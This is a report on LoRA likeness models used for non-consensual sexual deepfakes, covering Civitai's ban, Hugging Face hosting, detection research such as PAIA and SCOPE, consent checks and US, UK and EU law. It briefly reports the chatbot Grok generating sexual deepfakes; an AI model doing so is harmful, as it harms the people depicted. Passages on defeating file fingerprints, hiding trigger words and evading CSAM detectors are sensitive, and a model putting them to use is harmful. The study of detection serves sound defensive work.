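Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, describes an account with more than a dozen LoRAs explicitly intended for making fake nude pictures of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Hugging Face had no age check on any of them. The site also hosted many LoRAs of entertainers, including some of women who had become famous as teenagers. Most of the accounts from the first investigation still existed, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files, including the model of the teenage-looking actress.

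Hugging Face acted on specific links, but a year after the first reports, journalists could still find files whose names showed that they broke its policy. Neither investigation tried to count everything on the site, so they can't show whether the number of likeness models rose or fell. They do show that enforcement depended largely on outsiders such as journalists, who may look for models of celebrities but are unlikely to search for a LoRA of the teacher.

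Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the AI Forensics study of Hugging Face's Spaces found a similar gap between policy and practice.

Payment companies probably have less influence over Hugging Face than they had over Civitai. According to Transformer, Hugging Face has passed $100 million in annualized revenue. It is best known as a general repository for AI models and datasets, and likeness models are a tiny part of what it hosts. A payment company that threatened to leave over them would be threatening a large and mostly uncontroversial business, so effective pressure would more likely come from lawmakers, investors or large customers.

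### Civitai after the ban

Card payments did not return quickly after the ban, although Civitai had told users in May to expect them within about a month. The site relied on gift cards and cryptocurrency instead, and it reported that the number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. That drop reflects every change that year, so it does not measure how many customers came for likeness models. Most of it is probably due to the difficulty of paying without a card.

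Card payments returned in October 2025 on a separate site called Civitai Green, which excluded adult content. Customers there could buy "Green Buzz" through Stripe, a large payment processor. The main site kept its adult content and its own currency, "Yellow Buzz". Users could no longer spend "Blue Buzz", which they earn for free through activity, on adult pictures, but they could still spend it on training LoRAs. Civitai said the restriction would make it more expensive for people to test harmful requests against its safety filters.

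Civitai has since reversed the roles of its sites. *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a sales page from its competitor Sogni, dates the split to April 2026, when it says the full catalog and adult content moved to civitai.red, with payment only in cryptocurrency. Sogni has reason to make the change sound inconvenient, but Civitai's own update notes, collected by Releasebot, also describe civitai.com as the restricted site and civitai.red as the one that allows adult content. The notes mention both card-paying members and cryptocurrency deposits.

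Civitai updated its terms twice in autumn 2026. In September, it revised the rules on sexual content for civitai.red. In October, it added a ban on violence against minors to both sites and reworded civitai.com's ban on sexual content involving minors. None of the updates up to 20 November concerned real people, so the 2025 ban apparently still applied at the start of December. Since October, users have been able to appeal the removal of their models through a form on the site, which might help if moderators mistake an invented character for a real person.

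Recent changes to the site have made the ban harder to enforce. In October 2026, Civitai stopped checking the captions users supply when training a model on the site, and now checks only the trigger word, which calls up the subject. The maker can choose any trigger word, so the check catches a person's name only if the maker uses it as the trigger. The site's generator also offers several editors that accept reference pictures, including FLUX 3 Image and Flux.3 Klein, which take up to ten each. Someone could upload a photograph of the teacher to one of these editors, though Civitai can inspect such requests.

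In November, Civitai also began letting users hire makers directly for custom work such as a LoRA. It holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the result. The ban on real people presumably covers these commissions, but they create the same incentive as bounties did. Researchers can study them only if the requests are public.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote that bounties requesting depictions of real people, both sexual and non-sexual, were still on Civitai when they finished their paper. In February 2026, Biometric Update repeated a finding by MIT Technology Review that the responses were available too. The researchers stopped collecting data in January 2025, so this doesn't show that people were still posting new requests. Civitai may simply not have removed its old pages. But if an old response includes a working LoRA, people can still use it to make images of the person it depicts.

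### Surviving files and harder access

A ban on one site can't delete the copies that people already have. By January 2025, users had downloaded the average "Celebrity" model 433 times, so most of the deleted models probably still exist on somebody's computer. No ban would have made the files disappear after two and a half years of open distribution.

The removal made likeness models harder to get. Two popular sites stopped offering them, and the copies that 404 Media found were hidden from ordinary searches. New makers lost a large audience, the leaderboard and the chance to earn money. The removal probably deterred casual users more than members of groups that exchange such files, who could ask each other for copies.

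Some evidence suggests that people are now learning to make their own. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, an analysis with the American Sunlight Project, searched the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, for 41 terms related to AI images. It found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September 2026, or about 320 a day. Discussion increased in late June and peaked in early August. Users shared dozens of guides to running image models on their own computers, and Hugging Face was among the five sites they linked to most often.

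Many of the posts had nothing to do with NCII, but the guides regularly drew replies from people who wanted to make it. Open Measures links the increase partly to the closure in May 2026 of another 4chan board, where people had requested NCII, and to the Take It Down Act's rules for platforms, which took effect that month. Both came a year after Civitai's ban, so the analysis is little evidence of the ban's effects. It does suggest that when a place for requests closes, some of its users try to make the images themselves. Others may give up, but forum posts can't be used to count them.

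Download figures would be a better test of Civitai's ban. Users downloaded "Celebrity" models 14.9 million times in roughly 26 months, or about 573,000 times a month. For the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face to replace that traffic, each would need

$$\frac{14{,}900{,}000}{26\times 5{,}000}\approx 115$$

downloads a month. The true figure is probably higher, because Civitai had fewer models and visitors in its early months. Hugging Face publishes monthly download counts, and the list of deleted models includes a digital fingerprint for each file, so researchers could identify exact copies and add up their downloads. If the total were far below 573,000, the re-uploads on Hugging Face would not have made up for the removal.

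Researchers would also have to count new likeness models on other hosts and forums. Butler's study covers two forums after the ban, but it has no matching count from before May 2025, so it can't show a change. Because uploads to Civitai were growing when the ban came, researchers would need to compare the new count with the number people would have made if that growth had continued, rather than the number from the month before the ban.

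A fall in downloads would still not prove that fewer people were harmed, because some users may have switched to image editors that need only a photograph. To detect such a switch, researchers would need to compare how many different people appeared in newly posted NCII, or reported it to helplines, before and after the ban, ideally with a record of which kind of tool produced the pictures. Repeating the bounty study by Ghosh and colleagues, who published their data and code for this purpose, would show whether users had stopped requesting content depicting real people on Civitai, but not whether they had started requesting it elsewhere.

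## How a host can find and refuse models of real people

A host that bans likeness models, as Civitai did in 2025, has to recognize them among users' uploads. It can check the page the uploader fills in, the sample pictures, the file itself and the complaints it receives. To make exceptions for people who agreed, it also needs proof of their consent.

### Names, tags and training records

The easiest check is a text search. Hawkins and colleagues found that makers usually named a "Celebrity" model after the person it depicted, so a program could have found most of these files by searching titles for a list of names. Makers choose these titles because they want strangers to find their work. After a ban, they have a reason to hide the name, and the people who moved Civitai's files to Hugging Face did hide it.

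The file may contain more information than its page, because training programs often write a record of the training into it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting site for the UK AI Security Institute. About 21 percent contained a detailed record, including how often captions and trigger words appeared in training. Another 45 percent listed little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. An uploader who renames a file may forget to remove the person's name from the recorded captions. But anyone can delete or rewrite the record without changing the pictures the adapter produces.

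A list of celebrities would not include a schoolteacher's name. A host could instead flag every model title that looks like a full personal name and ask the uploader who it refers to, though this would also flag many fictional characters.

### Comparing sample pictures with known faces

A host can run a file's sample pictures through a face recognition network and compare them with a database of known people. This catches a file whose name is meaningless but whose sample pictures show a recognizable face. It misses a file whose page shows no face. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that sample pictures are often few, poor or missing.

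False matches are a bigger problem. Suppose the host's list has 30,000 people, and its match threshold gives a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000. A face that belongs to nobody on the list then produces, on average,

$$30{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=3$$

false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it produces none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000}\approx 0.05$$

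The system would therefore flag about 95 percent of innocent faces.

If 1,000 files whose faces belong to no one on the list arrive in a day, staff must review 3,000 false matches. At one minute each, that takes 50 hours, which requires more than six full-time reviewers. If 50 models of people on the list arrive the same day and the system catches them all, about one flagged file in 20 is a real case. Reviewers who dismiss 19 of every 20 flagged files will probably dismiss some real cases too.

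To limit false matches to one per 100 innocent faces, the host would need a false-match rate of 1 in 3 million, and would miss more real likenesses. Even a list of only the 8,243 people whom Wagner and Cetinic identified on Civitai would produce 0.8 false matches per face at a rate of 1 in 10,000. It's better to get a name from another check first. If the training record mentions an actor, the host can compare the face with that actor alone, and the chance of a false match is then 1 in 10,000.

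False matches would hurt makers of synthetic characters most. An invented face is about as likely to match someone on the list as a real stranger's face, but a real stranger can confirm that the model depicts them, and no one can sign a release for an invented person. The maker could show the training pictures and explain how they were made, and a reviewer would then have to decide whether the resemblance to an actor is accidental. A host that automatically refused every match would refuse nearly all invented people.

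### Generating test pictures

If the model's page shows no useful pictures, the host can load the adapter and generate some. To do this, the host needs a prompt that produces the person's face, and the maker may have chosen any word as the trigger.

Yuan and colleagues trained 50 LoRAs, each on a different celebrity, and tested six combinations of a method for finding a prompt and a method for recognizing the person in the resulting image. Guessing would have been right half the time. Checks that used prompts from an image-captioning program took about 75 seconds each and were right in 53 or 57 percent of cases, depending on the combination. Checks that searched for better prompts took 16 to 34 minutes each and were right in 51 to 75 percent.

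Their own method, PAIA, generates no pictures. The host takes about ten photographs of the person it suspects, adds noise to them, and has the model estimate that noise with and without the adapter:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{W'}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\right\|^2-\left\|\epsilon_{W}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $W$ stands for the base model's weights, $W'$ for the weights with the adapter, $z_t$ for the noisy latent and $p$ for the encoded prompt. An adapter trained on this person should lower the error more for these photographs than for photographs of other people. A detector trained on the values for 100 pictures of other celebrities checks whether the result is unusual. Because the real trigger word is unknown, PAIA ignores the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers in the noisier half of the steps, where the prompt has the most effect.

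PAIA was right in 92 percent of cases. It detected 94 percent of the celebrities that the adapters depicted and wrongly reported about 10 percent of those they didn't depict. Yuan and colleagues also report more than 90 percent accuracy on 690 models from Civitai, including 174 of celebrities.

An error rate of 10 percent is too high for checking a file against a long list of people. With a list of 30,000, PAIA would produce about 3,000 wrong answers per file, and the search would take almost 19 days at 54 seconds per person, the faster of the two speeds in the paper. PAIA is useful when the host already suspects that a file depicts one particular person.

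### Reading the weights

A host can also classify an adapter from its weights alone. Checking each file takes little work, but setting up the classifier takes a lot because the host first needs many adapters whose subjects it knows.

In the most direct method, *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) combined the entries of all the matrices $A$ and $B$ in an adapter into one vector, with almost 6 million numbers for the whole network. Principal component analysis then reduced each vector to its position along at most 160 directions. To identify a new adapter, the computer finds the nearest stored adapters and checks their labels. A classifier, which learns boundaries between labeled groups, can replace this search. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* had earlier used linear classifiers to read facial traits from adapters.

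Liu and colleagues trained 30 LoRAs for each of 140 painters. When they grouped LoRAs that had not been used to build the space, the groups matched the painters with a score of 96.5, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best image-based method scored 89, even though it used the original training pictures. The main tests covered painters and architectural styles, not faces.

Flattening can give very different vectors for two adapters that behave identically, because doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. Adapters of different ranks also have vectors of different lengths. Liu and colleagues avoided these problems in their main tests by training all the adapters at rank 16 with the same settings, but uploaders don't all use the same rank and settings.

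Africa and colleagues start from the product instead. In the simplest case, the adapter's change to one matrix is

$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w\,a^{\top},\qquad \Delta W x=\gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,w$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs $x$ trigger the change, $w$ is what the adapter then adds to the layer's output, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the change. A real adapter is a sum of several such terms, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition orders them by strength. Africa and colleagues take the direction of $w$ from the strongest term in each cross-attention layer and join these directions into one vector, which has 12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A simple classifier takes this vector as input and needs no prompt, picture or graphics card.

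The classifier scored 0.976 on 957 adapters in seven categories, such as birds, textures and faces, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Liu and colleagues' original method scored 0.673 on the rank-16 adapters in this set. Among 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces, the classifier separated children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993. Adding noise as large as the weights lowered the age score only slightly, and rescaling the adapter had no effect.

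These results show that the weights reveal what kind of face an adapter draws, but not that a host could pick out one person among thousands, which is much harder. The synthetic collection that Grävinghoff and colleagues analyzed would suit a first test, since it contains about seven adapters per person. A researcher could check how often an adapter's nearest neighbor depicts the same face.

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) examine the adapter's effect on the model instead of the adapter's numbers. Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise to the model with the adapter loaded and records the activity inside the network without decoding a picture. It needs a graphics card. When Africa and colleagues ran both methods on their seven categories, Gaussian probing scored 0.986, and the two combined scored between 0.993 and 0.995.

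### Naming an unknown subject

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, which, unlike the methods so far, needs neither a list of suspects nor a set of categories. It uses the other half of each term, the vector $a$. If the adapter reacts to a word, that word's vector should point in nearly the same direction as $a$.

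SCOPE first scores words and word fragments by this alignment, then combines the best ones into prompts and improves them over 100 rounds. It generates no pictures until it has a short list of prompts, which it then tries with and without the adapter. It chooses a prompt whose pictures are consistent, resemble those from the other prompts on the list and differ from the base model's. For one actor, the chosen prompt contained pieces of both the first and the last name, although the search had received neither.

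For adapters of real people on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pictures SCOPE found had an average distance of 0.078 from pictures made with the real trigger word, where 0 is a perfect match. The best earlier method that also worked without hints had a distance of 0.396. SCOPE's distance rose to 0.224 when the maker had used a meaningless string as the trigger word. Qiu and colleagues count anything up to 0.3 as a success, but they measure distance with CLIP, which is poor at telling people apart. A distance of 0.224 could mean a different person who looks broadly similar, so the host would still have to compare faces.

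A maker who knows about SCOPE can train the adapter to spread its reaction over many directions, but this hid the subject in only 4 percent of the adapters that still worked for their maker. A more serious limit is that Qiu and colleagues tested SCOPE only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 69 percent of the LoRAs were for FLUX models, which have a different design.

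| Study | Main subjects tested | Were they faces? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Painters, architectural styles | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Celebrities, cartoon characters | Yes, one suspected person at a time |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Sexual and non-sexual content | Not tested for identity |
| Africa and colleagues | Age groups and six other kinds of content | Yes, by age only |
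| Qiu and colleagues | Real and synthetic people, anime characters, styles | Yes, by identity |

### Adapters made for child abuse imagery

A host that suspects an adapter produces child sexual abuse material cannot check by generating test pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that even attempting to generate such material is illegal in the United States, whatever the purpose. They also report that offenders fine-tune models on particular children, including known victims, so some of these adapters are likeness models too.

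Their team, which included the child-safety organization Thorn, got lawful access to real adapters of this kind from authorized organizations and tested Gaussian probing on them. They report that the method reliably separated these adapters from harmless ones.

Africa and colleagues used only harmless substitutes. They ran a detector trained on the age groups on 627 adapters unrelated to age, and it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group. In another test, the adapters drew a certain age group only in response to a secret trigger word. The detector still recognized the adapters whose hidden age group was children, with a score of 0.96. It is unknown whether these results hold for adapters that combine children with sexual content. The team also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector and withheld the details.

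A host can act on these alerts more readily than on a face match. Consent could not make such an adapter acceptable, so a reviewer only has to establish what it is for. When an adapter depicts an adult in ordinary clothes, a reviewer who recognizes the person still has to find out whether they consented.

### Complaints and repeat uploaders

Of these checks, only a complaint is likely to identify a model of the schoolteacher, whose face is in no database. A complaint takes little computing time, but a staff member has to read it and decide what to do. The teacher also has to learn that the file exists, and the uneven notices on Civitai's bounties show how easily a host can fail to help people find out. If the teacher complains and sends ten photographs, the host can run PAIA on the file instead of having a moderator judge the likeness by eye.

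After removing a file, the host can block exact copies by their digital fingerprint, but changing a single number in the file defeats this. The directions that Africa and colleagues extract should be harder to disguise, since rescaling or rounding the weights hardly affects them. A host could keep these directions for every model it removes and hold any upload that closely matches them for review. This would catch altered copies without storing anyone's face, although a new LoRA trained on other photographs of the same person might get through.

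Limits on repeat uploaders could have had a large effect on Civitai, where 2,804 accounts published 34,439 "Celebrity" models. If the site had banned likeness models from the start and closed each account after its first violation, those accounts could have published at most 2,804 of them, or 92 percent fewer. This assumes that moderators noticed each account's first violation immediately and that nobody opened a second account. Holding a new account's first uploads for review would make a second account less useful, but it would also delay honest newcomers.

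### Editing an adapter before release

Someone may want to share a LoRA of their own face but not have strangers make violent or sexual pictures with it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAShield*, propose that the host edit the file before offering it for download. The owner names the unwanted concept, such as nudity, and the host looks for a new correction $\Delta\hat{W}$ that makes the following sum small:

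$$\left\|(W+\alpha\Delta\hat{W})\,c_t-(W+\alpha\Delta W)\,c\right\|^2+\eta\left\|\Delta\hat{W}-\Delta W\right\|^2$$

$W$ is a matrix of the base model, $\Delta W$ is the change the original adapter makes to it, and $\alpha$ is the adapter's strength. As in Unified Concept Editing, the first term redirects the text vector $c_t$ of the unwanted concept to the vector $c$ of a harmless one. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, keeps the edited adapter close to the original. A language model supplies synonyms to cover other wordings, and the calculation also guards against small changes in the weights. The host then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank. The whole process takes about 14 seconds and needs no training pictures.

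Editing an adapter for a 3D-rendering style lowered a nudity detector's score from 0.63 to 0.02 on one popular checkpoint. With a second LoRA that changes how much clothing people wear, the score was 0.08 for the edited adapter and 0.70 for the unedited one. There is less evidence for faces. The main tests included only one real person, a politician, and the concept removed was blood. Chen and colleagues also edited a celebrity LoRA from Civitai against sexual prompts, but gave no scores.

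LoRAShield assumes that an honest owner asks for the edit and that downloaders have no unedited copy. Someone who uploads a LoRA of a former partner will not ask for protection. Chen and colleagues consider users who write clever prompts or combine adapters, but not those who fine-tune the edited file, because they argue that this would damage it. They acknowledge that someone could train a new LoRA on pictures made with the protected one. It is easier to get around the edit by generating one clothed portrait, which it allows, and giving that to an image editor. LoRAShield can therefore discourage casual misuse of a model that its subject chose to share, but it doesn't help a host find models made without consent.

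### Proof of consent

If an uploader says that a model depicts them, the host could ask for a short video in which they follow random instructions, such as turning their head or reading out a number. It would then generate test pictures from the adapter and compare the face in them with the face in the video. Because this is a single comparison, a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 means that a stranger's face would pass once in 10,000 attempts. The host could even use a looser threshold so that fewer honest people fail.

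An impostor could try to pass the check with a fake video of the victim. Requiring an identity document would make this harder, but it would give the host another sensitive record to protect. The approval should apply only to the exact file the host checked, or an uploader could pass with a self-portrait and replace it afterward.

A single adapter can also depict several people. Yuan and colleagues trained some adapters on two or three people, but SCOPE checks only for the strongest subject. An uploader could therefore pass the check with their own face while a second trigger word generates another person's.

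When the uploader isn't the person depicted, such as a film production with an actor's permission, the host would have to contact the actor and carry out the check with them. It should also record what the actor agreed to, since permission for a film poster doesn't cover nude images. The host can't tell from this check whether an uploader's partner consented freely.

A host that keeps face data risks having it stolen. At two kilobytes per face vector, a list of 30,000 people takes up about 60 megabytes, which a thief could copy in seconds. People can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Some face encoders also accept this kind of vector as input, so a thief could use the list to make the pictures that the host wanted to prevent.

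A host that uses face recognition to verify uploaders can delete the video and the face vector after the comparison and keep only the result, the date and the file's fingerprint, but one that screens uploads against a list has to keep the list's face vectors for as long as it screens.

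## Which laws reach the file, its maker and its host

Payment companies, rather than legislators, made Civitai remove its likeness models in 2025. Since then, Britain and the EU have extended their laws on sexual deepfakes to cover the tools that make them, while US federal law still mainly covers the images themselves.

One example helps to compare these laws. Someone trains a LoRA on public photographs of a living actor, without asking, and uploads it under the actor's name with a few clothed portraits as samples. People in the United States, Britain and the EU can download it. Anyone who loads it into a pornographic checkpoint can make sexual pictures of the actor.

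### Publishing an intimate picture

Since 19 May 2025, the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online, meaning an intimate picture that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in public, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher caused or intended harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult carries up to 18 months.

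The maker in the example commits no offense under this act by uploading the LoRA and its samples, because a LoRA is not a picture and the samples are not intimate. Someone who downloads the LoRA and posts a convincing nude of the actor probably does commit an offense. A court must order anyone convicted to give up property used for the crime, which could include a computer with the LoRA on it, but not anyone else's copy.

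The definition excludes pictures that are obviously artificial. A publisher might argue that it also excludes a convincing picture with a visible "AI-generated" label, although the label would do little to reduce the actor's humiliation.

The act entitles victims to restitution from a convicted offender but gives them no right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill, would let them sue over sexual deepfakes. Biometric Update reports that the Senate passed it in mid-January 2026. A bill also needs House approval and normally the president's signature to become law.

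In the EU, criminal law still differs from country to country. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) cited differences between national laws as a reason to hold providers of AI systems accountable under EU law as well.

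### Making a picture and keeping it

In England and Wales, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has been an offense since 6 February 2026, with a potentially unlimited fine, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. The creator can break the law without showing the picture to anyone. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) also describes an offense of requesting such a picture. That offense would cover a bounty for a nude of the actor, but probably not a bounty for a LoRA that the requester describes only as a likeness.

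The creation offense applies to the person who generates the nude. The LoRA's maker commits it only by generating one too, perhaps while testing the file. The offense protects private people as much as celebrities, but the police are unlikely to learn of a picture that stays on one computer.

The Take It Down Act does not cover a picture that its maker keeps private, but Transformer notes that some US states have made it a crime to create such pictures.

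Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using an AI system to make sexual deepfakes without consent. Commentators disagree about whether the ban covers people who do this at home. Alexandersson's *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026), an article on a Swedish digital rights site, calls making such a picture on a home computer a direct breach of the ban. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, concludes that what private individuals do remains largely a matter for national criminal law.

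The act's wording favors William Fry's reading. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act with the latest changes marked, includes an exemption for individuals who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The ban on use also applies only to "deployers", a term the act defines to exclude personal use. A business that sold sexual pictures of the actor could not rely on this exemption.

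### Making or supplying the tool

England and Wales have the clearest law against the file itself. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offense to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use in creating intimate deepfakes or helping to create them. A thing can be a program, a service or electronic information, so a LoRA qualifies even though it can't generate a picture without a checkpoint. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offense also covers acts abroad by UK nationals and companies, and managers are liable if a company commits it with their consent or connivance.

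The difficult words are "for use". A court has to decide whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker made or supplied the file for that purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the maker was thinking. This helps them with the LoRAs Transformer found on Hugging Face, whose file names showed they were designed for a model used mainly for pornography.

The actor's LoRA is a harder case. Its name and samples suggest a fan's project, and a reasonable person might accept it as one even knowing that some downloaders will misuse it. The court could also consider where the maker advertised the file, what else they had uploaded and how they answered questions about nudity. Without such evidence, a conviction seems unlikely.

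A maker who meets the "for use" test can still avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. A line in the description asking people not to misuse the adapter would hardly be enough. Editing the adapter to resist sexual prompts, as LoRAShield does, would give the maker a stronger argument, though no one yet knows whether a court would accept it.

A separate offense for tools that create child sexual abuse images also covers possessing such a tool. In August 2026, the official text of that provision, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still listed it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

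The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes depends more on how a product works. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the AI Act. Providers may not place an AI system on the market if its intended purpose is to make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also applies if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them.

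The second situation matters most for general image tools. Most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested would undress a person on request without any modification, and a provider could hardly call that result unforeseeable. The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. William Fry thinks a provider that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its measures were adequate.

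The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover prohibited systems, so an open license is no defense. The way a model was released does affect what a provider should do under the Act about misuse discovered later, which makes sense because the developer of an open model can't recall the copies.

It is unclear whether the actor's LoRA counts as an "AI system" under the AI Act. According to the Act's introduction, even a complete model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, and a LoRA is only an addition to a model. Alexandersson notes that the ban does not obviously cover distributing weights, but then states that a person who makes a LoRA for undressing people is the provider of a prohibited system.

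If a LoRA does count, the maker's stated purpose matters. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, a provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documentation determine the intended purpose, and a provider can be someone who gives the system away. Clothed samples and a neutral description therefore point to a lawful purpose. An authority would have to argue that sexual pictures were foreseeable and easy to produce. Civitai's history supports the claim that they were foreseeable. To show that they were easy to produce, the authority could say that loading a LoRA into another checkpoint takes a few clicks, but the maker could answer that somebody else's checkpoint supplied the nudity.

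In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a company with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000.

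The answer changes with what people do with the same file:

| Event | Take It Down Act | England and Wales | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker uploads the LoRA with clothed samples | No offense | Offense only if a reasonable person would think it was for intimate pictures | Unsettled |
| The maker's page recommends a pornographic checkpoint | No offense | Probably an offense | Ban probably applies, if a LoRA counts as an AI system |
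| A user makes a nude of the actor at home and keeps it | No offense | Offense by the user | Personal use exempt; national law applies |
| The user posts the nude online | Offense, if the other conditions are met | Offense by the user | National law applies |

### Hosting the file and financing the host

Online platforms in the United States have had to have a removal process under the Take It Down Act since 19 May 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The person depicted sends a signed request that identifies the picture and states that they did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice. The act protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith, so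 they have little reason to examine doubtful requests closely.

The duty covers public sites that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. Civitai probably qualifies because it has galleries of users' pictures, and Hugging Face may too. The duty concerns intimate pictures, so the actor could demand the removal of a nude from a gallery but not of the LoRA that produced it. The user who posted it could generate a slightly different one the next day, and the actor would have to send another request.

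Britain has adopted a similar duty, also with a 48-hour deadline. Services must have systems designed to take down intimate pictures that people report, according to the wording in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). A lawyer quoted by IBTimes UK asked why the deadline wasn't 24 hours or even 12, and pointed out that many victims can't find where to report a picture.

The British law on tools goes further because it can also make a host responsible for files that users upload. The host is exempt if it did not know what a file was when the user uploaded it and removes the file promptly once it knows. A detailed complaint can therefore end the exemption. A host within reach of the British courts would now take a serious risk if it removed only some of the explicit LoRAs reported to it, as Hugging Face did in 2025. It could probably leave the actor's LoRA online, since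 a complaint that the LoRA depicts a real person doesn't show that it is for intimate pictures.

The EU's ban covers providers and deployers of AI systems, and a site that stores other people's files is not necessarily either. Such a site's duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to act on illegal content once they know about it. Alexandersson expects this to affect sites that distribute open models but leaves open how many files they will remove. When the ban took effect, the Commission asked what Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta were doing about undressing apps, though none of these is mainly a place to download LoRAs.

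*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that EU law still acts too late and relies too much on victims. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Those 46 are about one in six of the women members, but the count includes old search results and pages that only advertise undressing tools next to a politician's portrait. The researchers found manipulated pictures still online for eight members, all women, or roughly 3 percent of the women in the parliament. Even this smaller number supports their point that these women would have had to find the pictures themselves before anyone removed them.

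Shultz and colleagues want the law to require hosts, app stores, payment providers and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Unlike the private terms that payment companies applied to Civitai, a legal duty would set a public standard, and a host could challenge decisions made under it.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, makes companies liable if they knowingly help a service that makes sexual deepfakes. If a company keeps serving such a site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what it does, the law presumes that the company knew. This could affect a payment processor or a cloud provider. The law would be difficult to apply to a general repository like Hugging Face, because its primary purpose is not sexual deepfakes, and hosting the actor's LoRA alone would not change that.

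Section 230, a 1996 federal law, also shields US hosts from most civil claims and state prosecutions over what their users post. It does not shield them from federal prosecution.

In early 2026, authorities directed much of their effort at Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own computers. Biometric Update reports that 37 US state attorneys general took action over Grok's sexual deepfakes, two British regulators opened investigations, and French police searched the offices of X, the social network that offers Grok. It is easier to act against a single company that generates the pictures itself than against a LoRA's anonymous maker, a host and thousands of downloaders in different countries.

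### Rights that do not depend on sexual content

The actor may object to the LoRA even if nobody uses it for a nude. In many US states, a right of publicity lets people sue over unauthorized commercial use of their name or likeness. The actor would have a stronger case if the maker sold the LoRA or earned a bounty with it than if the maker gave it away. The teacher would usually have less to gain, because courts often base damages on a likeness's market value.

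Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, fits the example better than the sexual deepfake laws do. It allows a civil suit against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorization. The actor's LoRA has no other function, so the clothed samples would not help its maker. The act exempts speech that the US Constitution protects, such as satire and news. Suing the host would be harder. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity rights.

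In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers photographs of identifiable people, including photographs that are already public. It exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2003, under an earlier law, that this kind of exemption does not cover publishing someone's data on the open internet. The maker of the actor's LoRA therefore needs a legal basis. Without consent, the maker would probably have to claim a legitimate interest that the actor's own interests do not override.

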